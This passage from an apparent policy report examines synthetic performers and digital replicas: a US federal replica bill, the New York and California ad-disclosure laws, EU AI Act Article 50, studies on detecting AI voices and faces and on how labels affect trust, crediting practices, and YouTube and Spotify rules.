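The bill would preserve state laws that existed on 2 January 2025. These include California's two statutes, which took effect the day before, and Tennessee's. New York's December 2025 amendment might not survive, at least for films and other expressive works. The bill would not apply to past conduct, so it could not help Lehrman and Sage recover for what Lovo did.

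#### Takedowns and satire

A performer could send a platform a notice identifying the replica, and the platform would have to remove it as soon as technically and practically feasible. Services built around user uploads would also have to find and remove later uploads that match the replica's digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. The performer could ask a court clerk for a subpoena to find out who posted the replica.

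The bill exempts news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. It also exempts documentaries and biographical works, even partly fictional ones, unless they give the false impression that the person took part. No exemption covers sexually explicit replicas.

Critics doubt that these exemptions would protect much satire, because a platform must decide quickly and has more to lose by leaving a clip up than by removing it. Suppose a parody earns a platform $10, and its lawyers see a 1% chance that a court would reject the satire defence. With liability of $25,000 per work, leaving the clip up would cost $250 on average. In Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), Amy Bos of the technology industry group NetChoice said the bill gives platforms "a dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful material and called its appeal system unworkable.

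The text gives her some support. To appeal, the person who posted the clip must sign a statement in front of a notary, provide an address and accept that the other side can sue in federal court, so an anonymous satirist would have to give up anonymity. Even then, the platform can decide not to restore the clip. If it does restore it, it must wait at least 14 days, by which time a joke about the week's news may no longer be relevant.

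Senator Chris Coons, the bill's lead sponsor, calls it a "real compromise" that followed long discussions with those affected. The bill's supporters can point to its exemptions, appeal process and penalties for abusive notices. Someone who knowingly sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the satire exemption in good faith would count as knowingly sending a false notice. That should deter a celebrity's lawyers from sending notices automatically. YouTube and TikTok, which would have to handle many of the notices, both support the bill.

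Another safeguard limits a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica. This helps platforms that host crude cartoons or human impressionists more than those that host realistic AI parodies, which are digital replicas even if the satire exemption makes them lawful. Extending the safeguard to platforms that reasonably believe an exemption applies would answer much of the objection without weakening a performer's claim against whoever made the copy.

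#### Where the bill stands

The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, describes the vote as unanimous, but Roll Call reports that four senators raised concerns, mostly about free speech. Mike Lee said the draft might "inadvertently chill free speech". Alex Padilla thought the draft was much improved but wanted its duties to better suit music services, game developers and user-upload platforms of all sizes. The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since 24 June, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026).

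Ted Cruz, another of the four, blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites Politico. The Senate could still schedule a full debate and vote, but both chambers would have to pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

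## Must audiences be told, and does telling them work?

New York requires advertisers to tell audiences when they put a synthetic performer on screen, and California is due to require the same from January 2027. Neither state's advertising law applies inside films, games or songs, where European Union law generally requires only a discreet notice. People often can't tell synthetic voices, faces and songs from human ones, so labels give them information they would otherwise lack. But people also tend to trust and like labelled work less, so creators have an incentive to leave the label off if they can avoid being caught.

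### Advertising in New York and California

New York's law took effect on 9 June 2026. A business that makes an advertisement for its own goods or services must "conspicuously disclose" any synthetic performer it knows the advertisement contains. The law firm Croke Fairchild, in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), points out that the duty depends on the performer's presence, not on whether the advertisement misleads anyone. If an invented woman describes a face cream accurately, the advertisement still needs a label.

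The definition is broad. It covers figures that a company creates or modifies with generative AI or any "software algorithm", so extras made with older computer graphics may count. The figure need not be prominent, so an invented passer-by in the background could also count. The state's broadcasters welcomed some late exemptions but remained concerned about this breadth, according to the Associated Press report *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026).

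But the definition excludes anyone viewers can recognise, so a shampoo brand that licenses a digital replica of a famous actress does not have to tell viewers that she wasn't filmed for the ad. California's law has the same gap. The exclusion makes some sense as protection for performers, because the actress is paid for her replica, but less as protection for consumers.

The "actual knowledge" condition may leave a gap when a company hires someone else to make its advertisement. If a skincare company's agency uses a synthetic model without telling anyone, the company has a defence because it doesn't know. The agency does know, but it sells advertising, not skincare, and the duty to disclose falls on businesses advertising what they sell. The state could reply that the New York State Senate's text treats a company's agents as the company. A court would have to decide whether that makes the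 agency liable.

The law does not define "conspicuously" or prescribe any wording. A clear caption throughout a 15-second video would probably comply and pale text in the last half-second probably would not, but most cases will fall between the two.

The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation, little more than the $855.20 session fee for one on-camera actor, and $5,000 for each later violation. The law doesn't specify whether each advertisement or each showing counts as a violation. If each advertisement counts once, a brand that released ten without labels would owe $46,000. The law firm McDermott, in *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*, notes that the law gives private individuals no express right to sue, so enforcement will probably depend on the state attorney general.

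New York's labelling rule has three main exemptions. An advertisement for a film, series, game or similar work needs no label if it uses the synthetic performer in the same way the work does. Audio advertisements are exempt, and so are advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's speech into another language.

California's governor approved the state's law, SB 1050, on 16 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which sets no start date, so the usual rule for Californian statutes should bring it into force on 1 January 2027. The law does not itself make liability depend on whether an advertiser knew that an advertisement contained a synthetic performer. An advertiser that failed to notice one might still seek a defence under the state's general false advertising law, which covers claims that a business knew or should have known were misleading.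 It could also argue that it did not "create" a video it bought from an agency, because the duty falls on whoever creates an advertisement and causes it to be published.

California's definition is wider than New York's because it includes voices, but narrower because it requires generative AI. Unlike New York, California also requires a label only if the performer appears "prominently", which means demonstrating the product in the foreground, delivering the narration or sales message, or illustrating or reacting to it. An invented passer-by would therefore usually need no label.

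California also gives advertisers more guidance. A disclosure must be hard to miss and easy to understand, and its wording must be close to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted". The second wording would be false if a human actor also appeared.

Breaking the California law counts as false advertising. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of the bill put the maximum punishment at six months in jail, a $2,500 fine or both. The state's unfair competition law also applies, and it allows some private claims by people who have lost money. A broadcaster or platform that carries the advertisement has no duty until it receives a court order, and must then take the advertisement down as soon as it reasonably can. New York's law exempts the media entirely.

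Three advertisements show how the laws differ.

| Advertisement | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| An invented woman demonstrates a skin cream in a video | Label required if the business knows she is synthetic | Label required, in words close to the statute's |
| An invented voice reads a radio advertisement | No label | Label required, presumably spoken |
| A film trailer shows a synthetic character who appears in the film | No label | No label |

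Small changes to the facts can affect whether a label is required. If the radio voice narrates a video of the cream with nobody on screen, California still requires a label. New York probably doesn't, because its definition covers only visual and audiovisual performances. If the trailer uses an invented actress in a role that a human plays in the finished film, both states may require a label because the promotion no longer matches the work.

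SAG-AFTRA was the New York law's biggest supporter and sponsored the Californian bill. The American Association of Advertising Agencies opposed New York's law, arguing that it would create uncertainty for brands and undermine innovation. That argument has some force because the law's definition is wide and "conspicuously" is undefined, although a brand can avoid most of the uncertainty by labelling when in doubt.

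Californian legislators also expected a free speech challenge, so they wrote into the law that the label is a "purely factual commercial disclosure", a kind of compelled statement that American courts accept more readily than others. A state would find it harder to defend a law requiring film directors to put a similar notice in a drama, which probably helps explain why both states exempt promotions for creative works.

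### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act applies to both advertising and creative work. A model provider must mark its system's output in a form that software can read, such as a watermark or signed metadata. A deployer, meaning anyone who uses the system professionally, must tell the audience when content is a deep fake. For a film or advertisement, the deployer is usually the producer or advertiser.

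Deployers have had to label deep fakes since 2 August 2026. Providers had to mark the output of new systems from the same date, but had until 2 December for systems already on the market. The law firm Cobalt explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that nobody has to mark material that was in circulation before August. A provider that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

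In guidelines adopted on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) says that replacing a face or generating realistic speech in a specific person's voice, for example, requires a mark, but reducing noise or correcting colour slightly does not. A game that generates dialogue live, without recording it, may be exempt if marking isn't technically feasible and players know that AI is producing the lines.

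The deployer must disclose in a way the audience can notice without special tools, at the latest when they first encounter the content. A machine-readable mark does not satisfy this duty, because a viewer can't see it.

#### Is an invented person a deep fake?

The AI Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated material that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. An invented actress is not an existing person in the ordinary sense. On that reading, a studio would have to label a replica of a real actor but not a synthetic performer.

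The European Commission takes a wider view and includes figures that resemble someone who could plausibly exist, because a realistic invented person can also deceive people. Flying humans and talking mice fall outside the definition. The Commission's guidelines list "fully AI-generated actors", together with replicas and digital de-aging, among the uses likely to make a performance falsely appear authentic.

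The wider reading fits the law's aim of preventing deception, but it stretches the word "existing" a long way. In discussing the draft guidelines, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) noted that the Commission expected its interpretation to develop with court decisions. If the EU's Court of Justice rejected the wider reading, most synthetic performers would no longer need the label, but replicas still would.

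On the Commission's reading, the skincare video needs an ordinary, clearly noticeable label. The Commission gives the example of a realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product, and does not accept it as creative work entitled to lighter treatment. The radio voice probably needs a spoken notice if listeners would take it for a real announcer, but not if it plainly belongs to a cartoon character. The film trailer gets the lighter treatment.

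#### The lighter duty for creative work

If a deep fake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer may disclose it in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. The work's nature must be clear to the audience. Some advertisements may qualify, but not those whose purpose is only commercial.

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, gives deployers a way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to use an icon or label that people will notice under normal conditions, and they can add an audible notice, according to Munch (2026), *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. For creative works, the code mostly repeats the general duty, and Garina points out that it gives no detailed guidance on what a suitable disclosure looks like.

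### How little the law requires inside the work

New York's and California's advertising laws would not require an American studio to tell audiences that the lead actress in its film was invented. The same is true of a game in which every character has a synthetic voice, or an album by a singer who doesn't exist. Audiences might still find out from the credits or a platform's label, but these two laws don't require either one.

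In the EU, a film with a synthetic lead probably needs some disclosure, but the studio has a lot of freedom in how to provide it. A line on the streaming service's page for the film, or a card before the opening scene, might be enough. A notice in the closing credits might come too late, because Article 50 requires disclosure no later than the viewer's first exposure.

The Commission's examples exclude many voice performances, because voices that AI replicates for fictional characters in games, animation and audiobooks are not deep fakes if they deceive nobody about the narrators' identity. A game company could therefore use a cloned voice for a shopkeeper or a dragon without telling players. An audiobook publisher that names a human narrator on the cover but sells a reading by her clone would have a weaker case for not telling listeners.

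For music, the guidelines apply the lighter duty to AI songs that resemble the style of existing artists, but they give no example of a song with a wholly original synthetic singer. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, which suggests that a realistic voice could still count, but a record label could reasonably argue that releasing a song is not a claim about who sang it.

### Can people tell without a label?

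If listeners and viewers could easily recognise synthetic performers, labels would add little. Experiments suggest that most people can't do so reliably.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested listeners on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some spoken by people and some generated by AI. Their average accuracy was below chance. They often mistook human recordings for AI as well, so they were not just assuming every voice was real. Many relied on hesitations, pauses and changes in tone, which speech models can now imitate.

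Scam calls are very different from acting, but studies of other kinds of speech suggest something similar. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) asked crowdworkers to rate the naturalness of recorded and cloned voices without knowing which were which. The clones sounded more natural in some accents and less natural in others. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared human voices with clones and with synthetic voices that had no human counterpart. The clones sounded realistic, but listeners did not find them more human than real people.

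That second possibility, called hyperrealism, has appeared in studies of faces. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* describes earlier research in which people judged synthetic faces to be more realistic and more trustworthy than real ones. One explanation is that generated faces tend to be more average, which makes them feel familiar. Many of those faces came from an older kind of image generator, and faces from current systems are unlikely to be easier to detect.

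Knowing what a person looks like may not help viewers spot a synthetic image of them. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports this result from experiments that showed images at a reasonable size and excluded mobile phones. Someone scrolling past an advertisement would probably do worse. But the experiments used still images, and a feature film gives viewers much more time to notice an odd movement or expression.

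*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) tested whether listeners could tell a human song from an AI song. When the researchers paired the songs at random, listeners did no better than guessing. The human songs came from independent artists, so listeners could rarely rely on recognizing the singer.

In a smaller experiment, accuracy depended heavily on the music. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) reports that only 13.7% of listeners who saw no labels correctly identified the AI song when the music was calm, compared with 56.9% when it was upbeat. For the calm music, 80.4% thought the human song was AI. Accuracy that far below chance means listeners heard a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Some took small flaws as signs of a human musician, so the AI music may have sounded more flawed.

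### What people say they want

Surveys show strong support for labels. In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos published a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. 97% could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music in a listening test, and 80% wanted AI music to be clearly labelled. Deezer labels such music itself, so it had an interest in the result, but the support is too widespread to dismiss for that reason.

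However, people who say they want a label do not always respond to it as their answers would suggest. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study of news articles in which some readers saw detailed disclosures about how the publisher used AI and who checked the work. Readers said they preferred the detail, but it reduced their trust and subscriptions and made them more likely to check sources.

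This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because someone may want to know how a company used AI in order to decide whether to pay. On that view the disclosure worked, even though the publisher lost money.

### What labels change

The clearest effect of disclosure is a loss of trust. Across 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, according to *Unspectacular Feed*. The effect appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) adds that trust fell even among people who already suspected AI use. The experiments had more than 3,000 participants in total, but they covered AI use generally, not performances, so the size of the effect may differ for actors and singers.

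Labelling a work as AI-generated can also make people like it less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also describes an experiment in which 565 people saw identical paintings labelled as either AI-generated or human-made. Participants rated those labelled AI-generated lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning. The label would probably have a similar effect on songs and performances, since audiences value the person behind those too.

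News readers react similarly. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which readers considered headlines labelled as AI-generated less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when a human had written them. The researchers thought readers took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work. A more precise label, such as "AI-generated performer, written and directed by humans" instead of "made with AI", might therefore do less damage.

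The effects on emotion and behaviour look weaker. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) measured brain activity while people looked at labelled faces. The labels affected how people evaluated the faces but did not change a brain response associated with emotional processing. A viewer might therefore rate a labelled performer lower and still be moved by her, although looking at a face for a moment is very different from following a character through a story. *Unspectacular Feed* also describes research in which labelling social media posts made no significant difference to how much people said they would engage with the posts.

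The best evidence on persuasion comes from a chatbot experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). Participants discussed a policy with a chatbot, and some saw the EU's AI label. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The researchers could rule out the label having an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, so people had not missed it.

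If this carries over to advertising, a labelled synthetic salesperson may sell almost as well as an unlabelled one. That would weaken both the advertising industry's case against the New York law and the claim that labels protect consumers from manipulation. Skincare may be an exception, because viewers partly judge a cream by the skin of the person wearing it, and a synthetic performer's skin is no evidence that the cream works. A label that reminded viewers of this could reduce sales for a good reason.

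There is little evidence on willingness to pay. The closest is the fall in news subscriptions, but people choose a newspaper partly for its accuracy, which matters much less in a song or a thriller. To measure the effect on performances, a streaming service could randomly show or hide labels on the same songs and compare how often people skip or save them.

### Do labels punish honesty?

Suppose two companies sell similar songs with synthetic singers, and only one labels them. Many listeners will think the other company's singer is human, so only the company that labels its songs will lose trust and liking. The experiment on calm and upbeat music suggests that this loss could be large. Among listeners who misidentified the calm music, 79.1% preferred the AI version, compared with 14.3% of those who identified it correctly.

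Those figures probably exaggerate the effect of a label. The percentages fit a group of about 51 people, only seven of whom identified the calm music correctly, so 14.3% could be a single listener. The researchers also did not randomly assign listeners' beliefs about the music, so someone might have called a song AI because they disliked it. The painting experiment avoids both problems and still found a penalty.

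Hiding the use of AI is risky because people may find out. *AI-washing* (2025) asked about 400 people to judge companies after learning both whether each company said it used AI and whether it did. Companies that falsely denied using AI scored 2.12 on average for consumer attitudes, compared with 3.39 for companies that truthfully denied it. The difference was almost one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Part of it may reflect dislike of AI itself, because the truthful companies did not use AI.

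Participants in that experiment always learned the truth, but customers often don't. If a New York campaign would bring in $1 million in sales and a label would reduce them by 5%, labelling the performer would cost the company $50,000. If exposure of an unlabelled performer would reduce sales by 25%, being caught would cost $250,000 plus the state's $1,000 penalty for a first violation. A company that cared only about money would hide the performer unless it thought the chance of being caught was at least about 20%.

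The penalty hardly affects that calculation. If the chance of being caught were only 5%, disclosure would make financial sense only if exposure cost the advertiser at least $1 million in total, which would require a penalty of about $750,000. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to matter. New York's penalties could come closer to the required amount if its courts accepted that each showing of an advertisement is a separate violation.

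A compulsory label helps honest companies if their competitors also comply. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that disclosure reduces trust even when it is compulsory, but every company using a synthetic performer would face the same loss. Human performers would benefit too, because an advertiser who expected the label to put customers off would have another reason to hire an actor. Weak enforcement undoes much of this, since it most benefits the companies most willing to break the rule.

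A lack of reliable labels can also hurt people who don't use AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes research in which readers distrusted writing they believed to be AI-generated mainly when they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI work. Where nobody can check, as with books on Amazon, readers can suspect any title. Listeners in the scam-call and music experiments also mistook real people for machines. A human narrator with an unusually smooth delivery could lose listeners who suspect her voice is AI-generated, even if she has never used a voice clone.

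## Who gets credit for a synthetic performance?

Few rules cover who should be credited for a synthetic performance. When software alters an actor's voice, the film normally credits the actor, even if someone else's speech went into the result. Awards bodies have the clearest rules, and they honour only human performances. The music industry has a shared format for crediting AI, but it identifies the tool and not the people whose recordings trained it.

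### What a credit does

A credit shows casting directors, clients and audiences what work a performer has done, which helps her get more. It can also determine whether she is eligible for an award. For films released in 2026, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits the acting awards to roles that are in the film's legal billing (its formal list of credits) and were "demonstrably performed" by humans with their consent. An invented actress such as Tilly Norwood therefore can't win an acting award, as NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) points out.

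In music, a credit can also bring in money. Under the standard American licence for internet and satellite radio, featured artists receive 45% of the royalties, while session musicians and singers share 5%.

An ordinary acting credit covers both a person's appearance and her acting, because she supplies both. With a digital replica, one person may supply the face and another the performance. Crediting the person whose face appears can then harm her, since audiences may blame her for acting choices she never made. A performer who licenses a replica therefore needs a say in whether and how her name appears.

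SAG-AFTRA's film contract has long required producers to name every performer in the closing credits if the cast is fifty or fewer, and at least fifty performers if the cast is larger. The union and the producers wrote that clause for people who act in person. A performer whose replica appears in her place would be safer if her consent form specified the exact credit.

### When someone else drives the replica

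Suppose a little-known actor plays a scene and software gives him a star's face and voice. He still supplies the movement, timing and emotion. An accurate credit would name both people, perhaps with "performed by" before his name and "with the likeness of" before the star's. But a producer has a commercial reason to promote only the star.

The musical *Emilia Pérez* is a milder real case. According to GZERO Media's *An Oscar for AI-enhanced films*, the film-makers used software from the Ukrainian company Respeecher to blend lead actress Karla Sofía Gascón's voice with the French singer Camille's, which helped Gascón sing naturally in higher octaves. Gascón's acting credit was accurate because she played the role on screen, but audiences could not learn from it that they were also hearing Camille.

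The Oscars rule would probably not exclude the scene with the star's face, because a human performed it. But the Academy's announcement does not explain who would be nominated if only the star were billed. The Academy can ask filmmakers for more information about how they used AI, so it could at least find out who did the acting.

### *The Brutalist* and the limits of editing

Adrien Brody won the 2025 Oscar for best actor for playing a Hungarian architect in *The Brutalist*. He and his co-star Felicity Jones worked with a dialect coach and recorded their Hungarian lines themselves. NPR's *Why an acting voice coach isn't angry about Adrien Brody's AI-assisted Oscar win* (2025) reports that the production first tried replacing some of the Hungarian with other actors' voices. Dávid Jancsó, the film's editor and a native speaker, then fed his own voice into Respeecher to correct particular sounds.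 He wanted the dialogue to be good enough that "not even locals will spot any difference", according to *When does an actor stop, and AI begin?*.

Accounts differ on how much of the film this affected. In The A.V. Club's *Machines triumph over art once again*, Jancsó says that most of the actors' Hungarian dialogue "has a part of me talking in there". But TheWrap's understanding, in *'The Brutalist' Editor Admits Film Used AI*, was that the production used Respeecher only on a letter that Brody's character reads aloud for about two minutes, which would be about 1% of a film more than three and a half hours long. The director, Brady Corbet, said the tool only refined the Hungarian pronunciation.

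Jane Guyer Fujita, a dialect coach who did not work on the film, defended the change because Brody had learned and performed the lines. She told NPR that it seemed to have created a few jobs for Hungarian voice artists. She compared it to *Bohemian Rhapsody*, whose makers mixed Freddie Mercury's singing into Rami Malek's performance, which also won an Oscar.

The length of the altered passage matters less than what the software kept from each speaker. If Jancsó supplied only a few vowels, the pauses, emphasis and feeling were still Brody's, and the change was closer to the pitch correction that union contracts treat as ordinary editing. If Jancsó had spoken a whole line and the software had put it into Brody's voice, Jancsó's timing and intonation would have replaced Brody's, even if the audience could not hear the difference. From public accounts, the changes in *The Brutalist* look like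 editing, though Jancsó's word "most" leaves some doubt about how far they went.

The film's producers could have credited Brody's acting and also added a line such as "additional Hungarian voice" for anyone whose speech they used. Dubbing actors and singing doubles have the same interest in being named, whether or not the production uses AI.

This boundary also affects films and series that advertise that they didn't use AI. The closing credits of the 2024 film *Heretic* state that "no generative AI was used", and those of the 2025 television series *Pluribus* say that humans made the show. Such statements give some recognition to everyone who worked on a production. But without an agreed definition, one producer might count Respeecher's vowels as generative AI while another counted them as sound editing. A producer would also have to ask every effects company and sound studio it hired whether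 they had used generative AI. A more precise statement, such as "every voice in this film is a human recording", would be easier to check.

### Val Kilmer's posthumous performance

The most prominent recent posthumous replica is of Val Kilmer, who died in 2025. First Line Films had cast him years earlier as a priest, Father Fintan, in the historical film *As Deep as the Grave*, but he was too ill to play the part. ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026) reports that his estate approved the replica, was paid for it and supplied material for it. The company released a three-minute clip in early December 2026 and expects to release the film in 2027.

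The director, Coerte Voorhees, presents the credit as part of what Kilmer wanted. In The A.V. Club's *An AI-recreated "Val Kilmer" will appear in film*, he says Kilmer thought it was an important story "that he wanted his name on". This supports naming Kilmer, but it does not establish that he wanted credit for acting he never did, since agreeing to play a priest is different from agreeing to let software play the part.

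ABC News lists Abigail Lawrie, Tom Felton, Wes Studi and Abigail Breslin as the film's stars, but not Kilmer, though the final credits may differ. The film-makers could put his name beside the character's, as they would for any actor, but a more accurate credit would read "digital replica of Val Kilmer, created with his estate's permission" and name the artists who built it. If an actor's movements guided the replica, that actor should be credited too.

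The film-makers who used an AI replica of Val Kilmer told The Journal that they had followed SAG-AFTRA's guidelines. An estate can make a particular credit a condition of its consent. Kilmer's estate has good reason to do so, because he can't explain in interviews which choices were his. The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026) calls the replica "a hollow mimic", and an ordinary acting credit would attach that criticism to him. In *Top Gun: Maverick*, by contrast, Kilmer acted the scene himself, though the film-makers digitally altered his damaged voice.

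The Independent's *Oscars cracking down on AI in latest awards update* (2026) uses Kilmer's performance to illustrate the Academy's new rule. Kilmer did not perform the role, which is more likely to be the obstacle to eligibility than consent, since his estate agreed. The Academy revises its rules annually, and the current ones cover films released in 2026. If the film comes out in 2027 as planned, the next year's rules will apply.

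### A marketplace voice with an invented name

A customer who licenses a voice from a marketplace may know the speaker only by an invented name. Simon Patrick's voice on ElevenLabs, for example, is called Christopher. An audiobook publisher could credit "Christopher", "an AI voice" or "a digital replica of Simon Patrick's voice". Only the last would help Patrick build a reputation under his own name, and the publisher would need to know that name to use it.

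Marketplace terms can rule out any duty to credit the speaker, as ACE Studio's do. A performer who wants a public credit has to choose a marketplace that offers one or negotiate with the customer. If she can do neither, she could ask for a profile that links the voice to her real work, which might bring her live jobs, as Jessica Anne Bogart's clone did for her.

Anonymity also has advantages. A performer who can't approve scripts may not want her name on an advertisement for a casino or on a political novel. The music industry uses a numerical code, the International Standard Name Identifier, to identify contributors. A similar code for marketplace voices could record who the speaker is without printing her name. She could later claim the work or prove how widely customers had used her voice.

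### How the music industry records AI

DDEX, which sets data standards for the music industry, has updated the electronic message that labels and distributors send to streaming services with each release. Sound Credit (2026), which sells credit-management software, explains that the message can mark a recording's AI content as "All", "Partly" or "None". It can also list an AI tool as a contributor, as it would a drummer. DDEX describes the information about the amount of AI as "very simple" for now. The same message can state whether anyone may use the recording to train AI.

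Spotify announced its support for the standard in September 2025. Its *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* lists 19 companies working with Spotify on the standard, including the distributors DistroKid, CD Baby and Believe. In April 2026 Spotify began a trial of AI credits, which can show that a song used AI for its vocals but not its lyrics. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits*, the credits appear in the mobile app, and DistroKid's users were the first to get them. Artists choose whether to disclose, so a song with no AI credit may still contain AI. The distributor ONErpm now makes artists choose among four levels of AI use when they upload a track.

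A credit that lists only the software can hide the person whose voice was cloned. Suppose a session singer licenses her voice and a producer uses the clone for backing vocals. Sound Credit automatically leaves contributors that are entirely AI out of royalty splits and union forms. That makes sense for software, which nobody has to pay, but SAG-AFTRA's recording contract requires payment for a singer's replica. The union's *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025) puts the minimum for a session singer at three "sides" per project (a side is the union's unit for a recorded song). If the producer enters her clone only as a tool, she could be left off the forms that help her get paid.

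The law firm Venable (2026) argues that terms such as "authorized voice" need to keep the same meaning when a recording moves between companies, and that permissions should stay attached to the recording. A credit based on that principle could name the singer, confirm her consent and identify the tool.

In July 2026, record industry groups announced two voluntary labels for listeners, with support from SAG-AFTRA and the Grammys. According to IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026), an "AI-Assisted" recording must have a human lead vocal and human performances on the main instruments. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* reports that a generated lead vocal makes a track "AI-Generated", even if people wrote the song and played everything else.

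The Recording Academy's *69th GRAMMY Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026) allow only human creators to win and require each entry to have a "meaningful" human contribution relevant to its category. A song with a generated vocal can therefore compete for its lyrics but may be ineligible in a performance category. Whoever created the AI material cannot be nominated for that part. A featured artist must be credited and must have contributed more than accompaniment, so crediting a singer whose voice was cloned would not be enough on its own.

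The table applies the three systems to some typical recordings.

| Recording | DDEX marking | July 2026 label | Grammy for the vocal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human lead singer with generated backing vocals | Partly | AI-Assisted, if humans play the main instruments | Possible for the lead singer |
| Human songwriters and musicians with a cloned lead vocal generated from text | Partly | AI-Generated | Probably not |
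| One singer's performance converted into another's voice | Probably Partly | Unclear | Possible for the singer who performed |
| A song with no human authorship | All | AI-Generated | No |

The converted vocal is difficult to credit for the same reason as the driven film replica. One person sang it, but listeners hear another person's voice. Yes and no are both defensible answers to the July guidelines' question of whether humans "performed the lead vocal".

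### Crediting the people in the training data

An invented performer may draw on recordings of thousands of people. Its makers can credit themselves, the software and the character's name, but the Oscars and Grammys rules do nothing for the people in the training data. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025) argues that developers increasingly train AI on human music without artists' "consent, credit, or compensation". The case for crediting the people in the training data is that the invented voice could not exist without them and may now compete with them for work.

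Developers can reply that nobody can trace one output to particular people. Training on each recording slightly adjusts numbers throughout the model, and later recordings adjust the same numbers again, so the finished model has no separate section for each speaker.

In principle, a developer could measure a narrator's influence by training the model again without her and checking how much less likely it was to produce a given output. With 1,000 narrators, this would take 1,000 more training runs, and it could still give the wrong answer. If two narrators sound alike, removing either one changes little because the other remains, so both would appear to have contributed almost nothing. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging a person's effect over every possible group of contributors. But calculating it exactly would require a training run for each group, and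 forty performers can form more than a trillion groups.

Researchers estimate which training recordings influenced an output. They can compare the adjustments that each recording would make to the model with those that would make the output more likely. They can also make the model "forget" the output and see which training recordings it then performs worse on. Searching the training data for recordings that sound like the output takes less computation, but a similar recording did not necessarily influence the output. Sony has been developing attribution technology for music, according to AI Musicpreneur, a trade website.

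These methods can rank the recordings that probably mattered most, and a similarity search can find close copies. Crediting a narrator with an exact share of a voice, such as 3%, is much harder to defend because different methods can give different answers. Most methods also require access to the model and its training data, which performers rarely have.

This is a stronger objection to paying people for each output than to crediting them. Film credits name carpenters even though no viewer can tell who built which wall. Ethovox's agreement avoids the problem for payment too, by dividing the performers' share of revenue according to the hours of audio each supplied.

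The number of people to credit is a more serious difficulty. If each of the five million hours of speech behind Alibaba's Qwen models came from a different person, showing the names at ten a second would take almost six days. A web page could hold the list, but a developer that collected recordings in bulk may not know who the speakers are. Being listed among five million names would also hardly help anyone find work.

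Credit is much more practical for a model built from recordings of performers the company hired. The company has their names in its contracts and could publish them on a page that each production's credits link to. It should ask each performer first, because some would rather not appear to endorse a voice that might replace them.

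## What do platforms require of synthetic voices and likenesses?

YouTube requires uploaders to disclose realistic AI content, including performances that film-makers may leave unlabelled under New York's and California's advertising laws. Spotify does not require musicians to disclose how they produced a song, but since September 2026 it has put badges on artists who appear to be invented people. Both services may remove a copy of a real singer's voice if the singer complains. Neither bans invented performers, although Spotify now recommends them less and YouTube pays less for music made entirely with AI.

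### What uploaders must declare

The October 2026 version of YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to declare AI use that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't. Creators must also declare AI use that alters footage of a real place or event, generates a realistic scene that never happened, or creates music that is the main focus of the video. They answer a yes-or-no question about AI while uploading.

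YouTube requires a label on a realistic short film with an invented actress, because the scene never took place. It also requires one for a convincing replica of a famous actress, even if she agreed to it. Creators don't need a label if they clone their own voice for a voiceover or smooth their skin with a beauty filter.

The label may appear on the video player if the content is photorealistic, but animation and other unrealistic material may be labeled only in the expanded description, which many viewers never open.

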